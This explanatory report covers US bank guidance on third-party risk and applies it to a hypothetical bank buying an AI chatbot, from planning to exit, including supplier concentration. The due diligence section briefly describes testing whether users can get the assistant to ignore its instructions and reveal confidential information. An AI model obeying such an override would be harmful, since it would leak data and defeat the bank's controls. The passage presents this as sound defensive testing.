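# US bank guidance on third-party risk and its application to AI vendors

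## The 2023 guidance and what force it has

Third-party risk management is the work a bank does to control the dangers of relying on outside companies. The main official text on it in the United States is the "Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships: Risk Management" (the 2023 guidance), which three federal regulators issued together on June 6, 2023. It covers whatever a bank obtains from another company, including artificial intelligence, though it has no provisions specific to AI.

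Suppose a bank licenses a chatbot from a software company, the AI vendor, to answer customers' questions. The chatbot runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that can serve as the base for many different products. Another company, the model developer, trained that model. The bank usually cannot inspect the training data or the model's inner workings, and it may have no contract with the model developer. Yet if the chatbot misstates a fee or mishandles a complaint in breach of consumer protection law, the bank is responsible. In the Federal Register's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), the regulators hold a bank to its legal duties to the same extent as if its own staff did the work. The bank keeps those duties even if a contract obliges the vendor to pay for the damage.

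The three regulators (the agencies) divide the country's banks among them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Reserve Board oversees bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the other state-chartered banks. Until 2023 each agency had its own document on third parties. The FDIC's dated from 2008 and the Federal Reserve's and the OCC's from 2013, and the OCC had added frequently asked questions in 2020. The 2023 guidance replaced all four. According to American Banker's *Regulators propose joint guidance on managing third party risk*, the draft was the first time the three had acted jointly on the subject. The OCC's *Third-Party Relationships*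 (2023), the bulletin that sent the guidance to national banks, kept a 2002 bulletin on foreign service providers and other OCC publications that discuss third parties as supplements to the new text.

### The main concepts

The agencies define a third-party relationship as any business arrangement between a bank and another entity, even one without a written contract or payment. Their examples include outsourced services, independent consultants, referral arrangements, joint ventures and services from the bank's own affiliates. The definition therefore covers a free trial of an AI tool. It also covers the bank's arrangement with a long-standing software supplier that adds an AI feature to a product already in use, although the feature is a new activity within an existing relationship.

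Some commenters on the draft thought the definition was far too broad and proposed excluding low-risk activities, affiliates, or arrangements with no written contract. The agencies kept it broad because, they said, these relationships keep changing in form. They also deleted a sentence that generally excluded customer relationships, because some business relationships have features of both customer and third-party relationships. regreport.info's *Guidance for risk management in third-party relationships issued by agencies* reports that Jonathan McKernan, then a member of the FDIC's board, thought the deletion, which was meant to remove ambiguity, instead made it unclear whether ordinary depositors and borrowers were third parties. The FDIC tried to settle the point in a cover letter. An AI company that sells software to its own bank is plainly a third party, but McKernan's concern applies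 to one that only has an account there.

A definition this wide would be unworkable if every relationship called for the same care. The agencies therefore tie the amount of oversight to the risk. A bank adjusts its practices to its own size, complexity and risk profile and to the nature of each relationship, and gives the most rigorous attention to relationships that support higher-risk activities, among them "critical activities". An activity may be critical if it could

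- expose the bank to significant risk should the third party fail to meet expectations,
- have significant effects on customers, or
- have a significant effect on the bank's financial condition or operations.

Each bank decides which of its activities are critical, and the agencies accept that the answer will differ from bank to bank. A tool that summarises internal meetings would probably have none of the characteristics of a critical activity, while a model that decides loan applications could well have all of them. A chatbot falls somewhere in between, depending on whether it only explains products or can also move money.

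The draft had contained a further test, whether the relationship required a significant investment of resources. Some commenters asked whether that meant a monetary threshold, and the agencies dropped the test as imprecise. The change was sensible for AI products, because a subscription that costs a bank very little can end up supporting its credit decisions, and a spending test would have drawn attention away from it.

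The agencies say that a complete inventory of third-party relationships, with periodic risk assessments of each, supports sound risk management. The inventory identifies relationships that serve higher-risk activities and, where the risk warrants it, lists the subcontractors involved. Listing subcontractors is important for AI because a model developer that does not sell to the bank directly will appear in the bank's records only as another company's subcontractor. Commenters had read the draft guidance to mean that a bank must assess every subcontractor of every vendor. The agencies pulled back in the final text, which focuses instead on how well the vendor oversees its own subcontractors.

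The guidance divides third-party risk management into a life cycle of five stages: planning, due diligence and selection, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring, and termination. Governance applies at every stage. The board of directors is ultimately responsible for oversight. It makes clear how much risk is acceptable, approves policies and holds management to account. Management writes and carries out procedures, directs due diligence and monitoring, ensures that contracts are properly reviewed, reports to the board, and ends relationships that no longer serve the bank. The agencies revised this division of roles after commenters complained that the draft involved directors in day-to-day business. Under the revised division, directors can leave the study of a chatbot's error rates to management, but they need to know whether management has done it for the products that matter.

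### From the draft to the final text

The agencies spent nearly two years on the text. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Comment on Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2021) reported the draft on July 13, and the draft appeared in the Federal Register six days later with 18 questions for the public. After commenters asked for more time, the agencies extended the deadline from September 17 to October 18. They received 82 letters from banks, financial technology (fintech) companies, trade associations, consultants, nonprofits and individuals.

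Most commenters supported joint guidance built on general principles but disagreed about how detailed it should be. Some found the draft too prescriptive and feared that examiners would treat its long lists of considerations as a checklist. Others wanted more detail, including minimum standards. Several asked for a safe harbor for small banks that lack the staff to vet their suppliers thoroughly. The agencies shortened the lists and added that the examples were illustrations, not requirements, but they did not grant the safe harbor.

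Some commenters asked for guidance on artificial intelligence, as part of a long list of requested topics that included consumer protection and the use of alternative data. The agencies declined all these requests together because they had designed the guidance as a broad set of principles, not as a treatment of particular topics or types of relationship. They added that existing guidance on some topics would stay in force, and that the new guidance covered all third-party relationships whether or not it named them. They said they would monitor developments and consider further guidance where necessary.

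The agencies' decision to keep the guidance general has held up better than it might have. The comment period closed more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so AI provisions based on the comment letters would probably have dealt with credit scoring and fraud detection, and would have looked dated within months of publication. But the general wording leaves each bank to decide what counts as adequate knowledge of a vendor when the product's answers vary from one use to the next and the company that trained the model will not disclose how it did so. Large banks can pay specialists to work that out, but many small banks cannot, and the one recorded objection at the Federal Reserve was made on their behalf.

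### The disagreement at the Federal Reserve

Governor Michelle Bowman cast the sole dissenting vote, according to *Interagency guidance for bank risk management of third party relationships*, from the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA). In her *Statement on Third Party Risk Management Guidance by Governor Michelle W. Bowman* (2023), she accepted that banks must manage third-party risk and that the new text might make the regulators more consistent, but she objected that small banks would not be able to use it. The Federal Reserve's earlier guidance had come with practical aids, such as a 2021 guide to due diligence on fintech companies, and the new text left it uncertain whether community banks could still rely on them. The agencies promised new resources but set no date. She reported that the Federal Reserve's own regional supervisors had advised that such resources should be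 available when the guidance took effect. She called the result a "one-size-fits all approach". She also cited a 2018 Treasury report in which community banks doubted their capacity to carry out due diligence and manage vendors, "especially with larger vendors", a description that fits the big technology companies behind many AI products.

Christopher Waller, the only other governor to issue a statement, took the opposite view in a few lines. In *Statement on Third Party Risk Management Guidance by Governor Christopher J. Waller* (2023), he said the guidance would help banks of all sizes develop tailored approaches, and he welcomed the agencies' commitment to produce resources for community banks quickly. In their joint press release, *Agencies issue final guidance on third-party risk management* (Federal Reserve, 2023), the agencies justified the guidance on grounds of consistency and also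 pointed to illustrative examples meant particularly for community banks.

Bowman's charge is hard to sustain on the guidance's wording, because the agencies say repeatedly that practices should vary with a bank's size and complexity. Her practical point was stronger, since permission to tailor is of little use to a bank that does not know what a smaller version of the process would look like. Regulators later provided some of the help she had found missing. The Federal Reserve's list of supervisory letters for 2024 includes "Third-Party Risk Management: A Guide for Community Banks", and in 2026 the Board sought comment on another guide for the traditional community banks it supervises.

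### Legal force

The 2023 guidance is not law. The agencies write that supervisory guidance lacks the force and effect of law and imposes no new requirements, and each cites its own regulation saying so. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), the letter that sent the text to the regional Reserve Banks, repeats the point. A bank does not break a rule merely by departing from the guidance.

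The duties underlying the guidance are legally binding. Section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act provides for safety and soundness standards, which the agencies have implemented by regulation through guidelines on safe and sound operation. Related guidelines cover information security. Fair lending law, the prohibition of unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, and the laws against financial crime also apply, whether the bank or an outside company performs the activity. The guidance gives the agencies' view of how a bank that relies on outside companies can meet these obligations.

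An examiner who finds that a bank keeps no inventory of its AI vendors has not found a violation of law. If the examiner then learns that the bank does not know which vendor's model is scoring its loan applicants, and so has never checked the scores for discrimination, the finding concerns safe and sound operation, and possibly fair lending, and the agencies can act on both. They reserve enforcement for violations of law and for unsafe or unsound practices, whether by the bank or by its third party. The OCC's list of bulletins includes an August 2026 final rule on unsafe or unsound practices, which bears on when examiners may take such steps (OCC, 2026).

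Although the guidance is not binding, it also influences banks without any enforcement action. Examiners review third-party risk management as part of their ordinary work, discuss deficiencies with management and the board, and consider what they find when they rate the bank. Few banks will want to tell an examiner that they ignored the text examiners use as a reference. Lawyers read the guidance with this in mind. The agencies wrote only that keeping a complete inventory of third-party relationships "supports" a bank's judgment about changing risks, but Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, describes the inventory as something the agencies expect. The firm also notes that the agencies now acknowledge that people have read the 2023 text as discouraging arrangements with newer and more innovative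 companies.

### Changes since 2023 and present status

The agencies have not amended the guidance since they issued it. In May 2024 the Federal Reserve's consumer affairs division circulated it again by letter, but *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (Federal Reserve, 2024) describes the letter as an administrative step.

The agencies did not change the 2023 guidance when they removed references to "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity poses to a bank, from other documents. The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) announced on June 2, 2026 that the agencies had reissued 15 joint documents without those references, and the 2023 guidance is not among them. It had named operational, compliance and strategic risks as the dangers of using third parties, so there was little to remove. The list does include a related document on operational resilience, to which the Federal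 Reserve's 2023 letter refers readers.

An April 2026 rule slightly changed the law underlying the guidance by barring the OCC and the FDIC from using reputation risk in supervision. It also removes the term from the part of the OCC's regulations that contains its safety-and-soundness guidelines (OCC, 2026). Neither agency may encourage a bank to end a contract because of the other party's political, social, cultural or religious views. An examiner can therefore still press a bank about an AI vendor's security or financial health, but not about its politics.

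On September 11, 2026 the agencies, joined by the National Credit Union Administration, published draft guidance to replace the 2023 text. Comments were due by November 16, but on November 13 the agencies extended the deadline by a month in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) and parallel announcements. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) gives the new deadline as December 16 and reports that the bank regulators plan to rescind their existing guidance once the replacement is final. Until then the 2023 guidance remains in force, so it applies to a bank that signs with an AI vendor in December 2026.

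## Taking on an AI vendor, from planning to exit

A hypothetical mid-sized US bank, with $40 billion in assets, wants an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about fees, cards and disputed charges. It buys one from a software vendor, which runs the assistant on another company's foundation model and on computers rented from a cloud provider. The bank has a contract only with the vendor, and the model developer and cloud provider are the vendor's subcontractors. The 2023 guidance is worded generally, so the bank has to infer what each of the five stages means for a product like this.

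### Which guidance applies

The 2023 guidance covers the whole purchase. Some AI products also fall under the model risk guidance, which the agencies issued on April 17, 2026 to replace a 2011 text. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Credit scores and fraud scores are typical examples. Simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules do not count.

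One section deals with vendors' products. The agencies recognize that a vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret, but they consider that the principles of model risk management still apply. They regard it as sound practice for bank staff or an outside party to validate the product by checking that it performs as expected and finding its limits. The bank also tries to understand the model's design and the data behind it, and keeps comparing its outputs with real outcomes. If the bank has the model adapted to its own business, it documents and justifies the changes. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes these expectations as streamlined compared with the 2011 text.

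The agencies expect the model risk guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if the bank relies on many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that sent the guidance to national banks, a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance. The agencies can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

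At $40 billion the bank is above the marker, so the model risk guidance is relevant to the fraud score it licenses from another company, but not to the assistant. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. The agencies leave the bank to set controls for these through its own risk management and governance practices. Some products will combine both kinds of system. If the vendor's package includes a conventional model that estimates how likely a message is to concern fraud, that model arguably falls under the guidance, while the part that writes the replies does not.

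As a result, the bank has more specific guidance for its fraud score than for the assistant, whose behavior is harder to predict. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) supports dropping a framework that did not fit but warns that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors generative AI. The agencies have announced plans to seek public comment on the subject. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that mainly concerns generative and agentic systems.

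In the meantime, the bank can borrow methods from the model risk guidance, including two that suit the assistant. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest comparing the model with others. If a bank has to launch a model before validation is complete, they suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

### Planning

Before approaching vendors, the bank works out what it wants the assistant to do and whether it can oversee the assistant. The planning factors the agencies list in the Federal Register include strategic purpose, volume of activity, contact with customers, access to their information and indirect costs. If the plan involves a critical activity, management may take it to the board for approval.

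A sensible plan for the assistant would start with a written statement of permitted use. The assistant may answer general questions from bank-approved documents, but it may not see account balances, change accounts or advise on loans. With these limits it moves no money, and the bank could manage without it for a week. But it could still support a critical activity, because the definition includes significant effects on customers. A wrong answer about the deadline for disputing a charge can cost a customer the money, and the assistant could repeat the mistake thousands of times before anyone noticed. The bank therefore treats the relationship as higher-risk. If the bank later wants the assistant to block cards or send payments, it will have to assess the relationship again.

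The agencies also suggest planning how to move the activity to another company or bring it in-house. The obvious fallback for the assistant is the bank's call center staff, but the business case for buying it may depend on having fewer of them. A bank that halves its call center has no fallback unless it pays for spare capacity, and the plan should include that cost. The plan should also name the person who may switch the assistant off. Three sources told The Daily Record (2026) that supervisors have been asking financial firms about such "kill switches" and about who has the authority to intervene.

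Planning can also fail when no purchase prompts it. Cain's *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations* points out that fraud-monitoring, productivity and customer-service products increasingly contain AI, often with little visible change for the user. Suppose the call-center software a bank has used for six years starts drafting replies to customers after a routine update. Nobody assesses the risk because there is no new contract to sign, and the bank learns of the feature when a customer complains that staff promised a refund the bank does not offer.

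The agencies warn that prior experience with a company is not an adequate substitute for due diligence on the specific activity, so six good years with the old software are little evidence about the new feature. The bank can ask existing vendors for notice of new AI features and keep those features off until someone has reviewed them. It can also regularly ask vendors which of their products now use AI, since some will not think to mention it.

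### Due diligence

Due diligence is how a bank finds out, before committing to a vendor, whether the vendor can do the work, follow the bank's policies and comply with the law. Bank staff and technology companies often use the same words differently, and Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks* recommends the AI Lexicon for these conversations. A partnership formed by the Treasury produced this glossary.

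On security, the agencies suggest reviewing how the vendor restricts access to the bank's data and how its systems performed in penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. For the assistant, the bank would also test whether someone can manipulate it through conversation, such as by telling it to ignore its instructions and reveal confidential information. The vendor may also offer a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, an outside auditor's review of its controls. The agencies advise banks to consider whether the report's scope is relevant to the activity. For example, a clean report on data security would not show that the assistant's answers are correct.

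The financial review covers the vendor's accounts, access to funds and expected growth. A young AI company may also depend heavily on the model developer's prices, so the bank should ask what would happen to the service if those prices doubled. The agencies' points on resilience include recovery times, continuity test results and the possible end of life of software the vendor uses. Developers also retire old models, so the bank needs to know which version the assistant runs on, how long the developer will support it and what the vendor plans to do afterwards.

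Subcontractors are harder to evaluate. The agencies consider it important to evaluate both the vendor's oversight of its subcontractors and its contracts with them, but banks doubt that they can evaluate the contracts. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), four industry groups report on a roundtable of banks, technology companies and current and former regulators. Participants said that a bank could in some cases face legal obstacles to even asking to see these contracts. The groups want the agencies to confirm that a bank's obligations extend only to companies it has contracts with, though the bank would still assess how well those companies manage their own suppliers.

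This limit would be reasonable for the firm that runs the vendor's payroll. It is less convincing for the assistant, because the developer supplies the model that writes the answers, and the vendor may know little more about that model than the bank does. Even if the bank never deals with the developer, it should find out how the vendor tests each new version of the model, which it could not learn from a general policy on subcontractors.

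### When the developer will not disclose

Even if the vendor forwards the bank's request for information about the training data and the developer's test results, the developer may refuse. *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* (McKenzie, 2026) argues that banks are becoming accountable for systems that they did not design and have no real insight into. The industry groups point out that even a vendor acting in good faith may be unable to supply the information, because many modern AI systems are opaque.

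The agencies anticipated refusals, though not specifically this kind. They advise a bank to identify and document the limits of its due diligence, understand the resulting risks and consider how to mitigate them. The bank can seek other information, add controls or monitoring, or use a different company. If it cannot mitigate a risk, it has to decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after its controls.

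The bank might begin by recording what it requested, who refused and why the gap matters. Without the developer's test results, for example, it does not know whether the assistant makes more mistakes when customers write in Spanish. It then looks for other evidence. The developer may have published some documentation, and other banks may be willing to describe their experience. The bank can also test the product on 500 questions, in English and Spanish, for which its own staff have written the correct answers. This test is better evidence of the assistant's accuracy than the training data would be, because even a complete list of that data would not show how often the assistant misquotes the bank's fees.

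If the Spanish answers are worse, the bank can send those conversations to Spanish-speaking staff as an added control. It can also approach another vendor, although that vendor may use the same model. A named senior manager should decide what to do about any remaining risk, and record the reasons and a review date. The industry groups also want senior management involved when a bank accepts residual risk.

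A bank can tolerate secrecy about training data for an assistant that explains fees, because it can check the answers directly. It has no comparable way to check where customers' messages go after they leave its website, so it should be prepared to reject a vendor that will not disclose this. Secrecy about the model would be harder to accept in lending, where the bank must be able to give an applicant specific reasons for a refusal.

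The industry groups argue that examiners should not criticize a bank for failing to obtain information that is not commercially available. That is partly fair, because examiners cannot get a supplier to release a document by criticizing the bank. But if examiners stopped there, the most secretive suppliers would face the fewest questions. The advice in the 2023 guidance is better because it excuses the bank from obtaining the document but not from dealing with the risk. Due diligence has failed if the questionnaire on file has "proprietary" written beside the important questions and there is no sign that anyone followed them up.

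### The contract

The agencies list 17 subjects that a bank may consider when negotiating a contract. The table's terms for the assistant are inferred from seven of them.

| Subject | What the 2023 guidance suggests | Possible term for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | No use or disclosure of bank and customer information beyond what the service or the law requires | No training on customers' conversations by the vendor or the model developer, even with names removed, unless the bank agrees |
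| Notice of changes | Notice of significant strategic or operational changes | 30 days' notice of a new model version, with time to test it |
| Audit | Periodic independent audits of the vendor and relevant subcontractors | A right to run the bank's own tests and to read conversation records |
| Subcontractors | Notice of their use, and possibly a need for consent | The names of the model developer and cloud provider, and no replacement without consent |
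| Liability | Limits in proportion to the bank's possible loss | A higher limit for data breaches and for wrong answers that harm customers |
| Regulator access | Acknowledgment that regulators may examine the work and see relevant records | Records showing which model version gave each answer |
| Termination | Reasonable notice, an orderly transition, and return or destruction of data | Export of conversations and approved answers, and deletion of copies that subcontractors hold |

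Notice of changes deserves the most effort, because a bank that knows about an update in advance can test the new version before customers use it, rather than finding mistakes afterwards. Updates are also what most distinguишes AI from older software, since a new model version can change answers throughout the product without changing its screens or functions. Standard terms that let the vendor alter the service at any time would remove this protection, even if every other clause favored the bank.

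Liability is likely to be the hardest subject to negotiate. According to American Banker's opinion article, vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. Suppose the bank pays $300,000 a year, and the assistant wrongly tells 40,000 customers that a $30 charge does not apply to them. Refunds would cost $1.2 million, of which the vendor would owe at most $300,000. Insurance may not cover the rest. The same article reports that since January 1, 2026, insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. The agencies' list of contract subjects includes insurance, so the bank has reason to read the vendor's policy as well as its own.

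If a vendor refuses the bank's terms, the agencies advise the bank to consider whether the contract still meets its needs, how much risk the missing terms add and whether it can accept that risk. Otherwise, it can try another company, do the work itself or negotiate jointly with other banks. The vendor may have little room to compromise, because it probably bought access to the model on the developer's standard terms. If the developer gives the vendor only two weeks' notice of changes, the bank cannot rely on the vendor's promise of 30 days' notice.

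The problem affects banks of all sizes, but the industry groups consider it worst for small and mid-sized ones. The OCC (2025) has asked for public comment on community banks' difficulties with essential suppliers. Banks at the roundtable said they gain some leverage by showing reluctant vendors, including AI companies, specific passages of the 2023 guidance. Some feared losing that leverage if the agencies made the text more general. Morrison Foerster notes that the 2026 proposal omits the lists of factors for contracts and monitoring. The industry groups also suggest that banks report vendors that withhold necessary information, so that regulators can see patterns.

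The groups say a bank cannot credibly threaten to leave the dominant cloud and model companies. That argument is more persuasive for a cloud provider that supports much of the bank than for a customer-service assistant, which the bank can decline to buy or buy for a narrower purpose. If the vendor will not accept more liability, the bank can decide on its own to keep the assistant away from disputed charges, where mistakes cost customers most. A contract has failed if the bank first learns of a new model from its customers, or discovers after a breach that it has no right to see the records.

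### Monitoring

Monitoring lasts as long as the relationship. The agencies suggest watching performance, audit results, incidents, changes in subcontractors and complaint trends. Some commenters on the 2021 draft wanted the agencies to encourage continuous, real-time monitoring in place of periodic reviews, but the agencies declined to favor any approach.

The industry groups now favor the real-time approach because developers keep updating their models. They argue that a bank with live monitoring and tested "circuit breakers" (ways to isolate a failing system and switch to a backup) manages risk better than one with extensive paperwork and no plan for failure. They are probably right, but monitoring detects a wrong answer only after a customer has received it, so it cannot replace testing before launch. The groups also say the tools for real-time monitoring are still at an early stage.

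The choice of measure is as important as how often the bank checks it. A vendor might report the share of conversations that end without help from staff, but a customer who gives up would count as a success. The agencies warn against performance measures that reward volume or speed without regard for accuracy. The bank can measure accuracy by reusing its test questions whenever the model changes.

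An invented example shows how to read the results. Before an update, the assistant answers 10 of 500 questions wrongly, an error rate of 2%. After the update it answers 25 of 500 wrongly, or 5%. To judge whether chance could explain the rise, the bank divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, a measure of how much that difference would typically vary by chance. The combined error rate is 35 in 1,000, or 3.5%, so

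z = (0.05 − 0.02) / √(0.035 × 0.965 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 2.6

If the update had made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about 1 in 100 such comparisons. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the bank should restrict the assistant or return to the old version while it investigates.

With only 100 questions in each test, the same error rates would mean 2 mistakes before the update and 5 after. z falls to about 1.2, and a gap of that size would appear by chance roughly one time in four. Recording this result as proof that the update was harmless would be a mistake, because a test of 100 questions would miss a real rise from 2% to 5% about four times in five. Even with 500 questions, the bank would miss such a rise about a quarter of the time.

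The formula assumes a different set of questions in each test. If the bank asks the same 500 questions twice, it should instead count the answers that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right. In the example, z would then lie between 2.5 and 3.9, depending on how many of the questions answered wrongly the first time were answered wrongly again, so the conclusion would hold.

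Someone also has to read the 25 wrong answers, because even three mistakes about the deadline for disputing a charge could justify switching the assistant off, whatever the value of z. If all 25 were about branch opening hours, they would be a nuisance. Some may be correct answers that the bank marked wrong because it was using an old list of fees. Monitoring has failed if the bank gets monthly reports showing that the assistant was available and fast, but nobody at the bank can give its error rate.

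### Exit

A bank may end the relationship because the contract expires, the vendor breaches it or a better product appears. It may also have to leave quickly, for example after a safety breach in the vendor's system. One source told The Daily Record that regulators were asking whether banks had exit strategies for such a breach. The agencies suggest that banks consider alternative suppliers, the time and cost of a transition, the effect on customers, and how to handle data and system connections after the relationship ends.

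If the vendor suffers a breach, the bank switches the assistant off, sends customers to its staff and cancels the vendor's access to its systems. It retrieves the conversation records, which it may need for complaints, and gets confirmation that the vendor and its subcontractors have deleted their copies. The bank should already have the approved answers and the 500 test questions in its own files, to use with a replacement.

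Escrow, a traditional protection for software buyers, is weaker for AI. The agencies suggest that a bank buying software consider an escrow agreement, under which it obtains the source code if, for example, the vendor becomes insolvent. The code alone would not run the assistant, which also needs the foundation model, and the vendor holds the right to use that model. The bank would have to make its own agreement with the model's developer or adapt the code to another model, and either could take months.

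The telephone staff are therefore the only fallback available on the first day. The bank can test whether they are enough by switching the assistant off for a few hours on a busy morning and measuring how long customers wait. If the wait is intolerable, the bank still has time to fix the exit plan. A replacement vendor only partly solves the longer-term problem, because its product may run on the same foundation model or cloud.

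## Dependence on a few cloud and model suppliers

Many banks may depend on the same foundation model or cloud provider, even if they buy from different vendors. Regulators use "concentration" both for one bank's dependence on a single supplier and for many banks' dependence on the same one. A bank can reduce its own dependence by buying elsewhere or keeping a fallback, but it cannot control what other banks buy. A failure that stops many banks at once can do more harm than the same number of bank failures spread over a year.

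### Dependence within one bank

In their 2023 guidance, the agencies list "dependency on a single provider for multiple activities" among the points a bank considers when it assesses a vendor's resilience and reliance on subcontractors. They also mention it as a possible subject of regular reports to the board. They set no limit on such dependence and do not ask a bank to keep a second supplier.

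Suppose the bank with the website assistant also buys a tool that reads loan documents and another that drafts reports on suspected fraud, each from a different vendor. Its inventory lists three vendors and three contracts. If all three products run on the same developer's model, an outage of that model stops all three. The bank will discover this shared dependence only if it asks each vendor which model and cloud provider it uses, then sorts the inventory by the answers. Management could then tell the board that three products, one of them supporting a critical activity, depend on a company the bank has no contract with.

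This shared dependence is easy to miss because the agencies dropped the draft's term "critical subcontractor" and focused on each vendor's oversight of its own suppliers. Each of the three vendors could supervise the developer well without knowing that the bank's other two products depend on it, so only the bank can identify the overlap.

### Dependence across many banks

Suppose 100 banks each have an assistant whose underlying model is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If the banks all use the same model, all 100 assistants go down together for those 44 hours. Ten or more assistants will practically never be down at once if every bank uses a different model and the failures are independent. Each bank would record about 44 hours of downtime a year in either case.

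A careful bank that follows the guidance would therefore give a supplier the same risk rating whether few or many other banks use it. Even if the bank knew how widely its supplier was used, switching would cost it money, and much of the benefit would go to others. A faulty model update could also cause assistants at many banks on the same day to misstate the deadline for disputing a charge, and each bank would at first see only its own complaints.

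The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US financial regulators, warned in its 2024 annual report that regulators and companies can have "low visibility" into which suppliers financial institutions share, or even where those suppliers do the work. That makes it hard to judge quickly how far a disruption will spread. The OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025) quotes the council's warning.

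Some commenters on the 2021 draft asked for more flexibility in dealing with concentrated industries, such as cloud computing. Others wanted lighter treatment of suppliers that resist due diligence, because a bank may have no alternative. One pointed out that on-site audits are costly when a cloud company operates from many locations. The agencies acknowledged that banks sometimes have little negotiating power, but they refused to exempt any type of supplier or to accept weaker due diligence on that basis alone.

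The refusal was right for the individual bank, because its customers are no safer when a supplier is hard to replace, but it did nothing about many banks depending on the same suppliers. Several commenters had asked the agencies to address this themselves by applying the Bank Service Company Act to suppliers important to the whole system. The agencies refused in the same general terms they had used with commenters who wanted guidance on AI, and added that the guidance could not make changes that required new law. That answer was weak because the commenters had asked the agencies to use a power they already had.

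The 2026 proposal would not resolve the difficulty because, according to Morrison Foerster, the agencies would still tie risk management to each bank's own size, complexity and relationships.

### How much a backup helps

A hypothetical example shows when a second supplier is worth having. In it, each vendor's own software is down for 0.1% of the 8,760 hours in a year, a foundation model is down for 0.5%, and all failures are independent.

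With one vendor, the assistant works only when both the vendor's software and the model work, so it is down 0.5995% of the time (1 − 0.999 × 0.995).

If the bank adds a second vendor that uses the same model, the two vendors' software systems are both down 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or one-millionth. The model remains a single point of failure, so total downtime is 1 − (0.995 × 0.999999), or about 0.5001%.

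If the second vendor uses a separate model, customers lose the service only when both complete systems are down, which happens about 0.0036% of the time (0.005995 × 0.005995).

| Arrangement | Share of time down | Downtime in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 0.5995% | 52.5 hours |
| Two vendors, same model | 0.5001% | 43.8 hours |
| Two vendors, separate models | 0.0036% | 19 minutes |

The second contract on the same model prevents less than nine hours of downtime a year, though it may look like full protection in the bank's records. A bank that pays for a backup without asking which model the backup uses could be wasting most of the money.

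The figure of 19 minutes of downtime a year is too low because it assumes the two systems fail independently, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. If both run in the same cloud data centers, and a cloud failure stops both for a further 0.1% of the time, downtime rises to about nine hours a year. Using separate models on separate clouds would avoid that, but the vendors may still share a network provider or a login service.

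The calculation also assumes that the switch to the backup is instant and always works. If the switch fails one time in ten, perhaps because nobody has tried it since the last update, the bank loses about five and a half hours of service a year even with separate clouds. Regular trials reduce that risk but cost money, because the bank has to run its test questions on both systems whenever either model changes. Instructions written for one model may also work badly on another. When a popular model fails, thousands of other companies may switch to the same alternative within minutes and overload it.

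A second model is probably not worth the trouble for the assistant as long as telephone staff can take the calls, since people do not fail for the same reasons as a data center. A second model is easier to justify for a tool that screens payments for fraud around the clock, because staff could not keep up. The total hours of outage do not measure wrong answers in either case, and a second supplier may not prevent them.

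### How concentrated the supply is

The clearest figures are for core service providers, the companies that run the software behind a bank's accounts, payments and other basic functions. The OCC cites a survey that found the three largest served more than 70% of US depository institutions in 2022, and the largest served 42%. The OCC gives no equivalent figure for cloud or AI suppliers.

International regulators also have only a poor idea of how much the financial sector depends on a few AI suppliers. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The report described reliance on a few suppliers of generative AI as a potential weakness, but found that most authorities were at an early stage in monitoring AI use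 and lacked comparable data.

Regulators have raised the same concern about smaller banks. PwC (2026) reports that Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, said in June that supervisors were focusing on technology companies because smaller and regional banks may depend on the same software and infrastructure. Bowman, by then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed was working with service providers to understand the effects of advanced tools for finding software vulnerabilities. A flaw that such a tool finds in a shared product could expose every bank using that product.

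On October 20, 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, disrupted financial services in Britain and the United States. A defect in an automated system left other programs unable to find the address of an important database service in Northern Virginia. Amazon took about 15 hours to return all its services to normal, although many customers recovered sooner. Customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble using their accounts, and the failure also disrupted the payment app Venmo and the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood. The money in customers' accounts was safe, but a second bank card would not have helped someone who could not pay a bill that morning if it depended on the same cloud.

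### Direct power over suppliers

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank has another company perform certain services, its regulator may regulate and examine that work to the same extent as if the bank did it on its own premises. The bank must notify the regulator of the relationship within 30 days. The agencies' 2023 guidance refers to their legal authority to examine outside companies.

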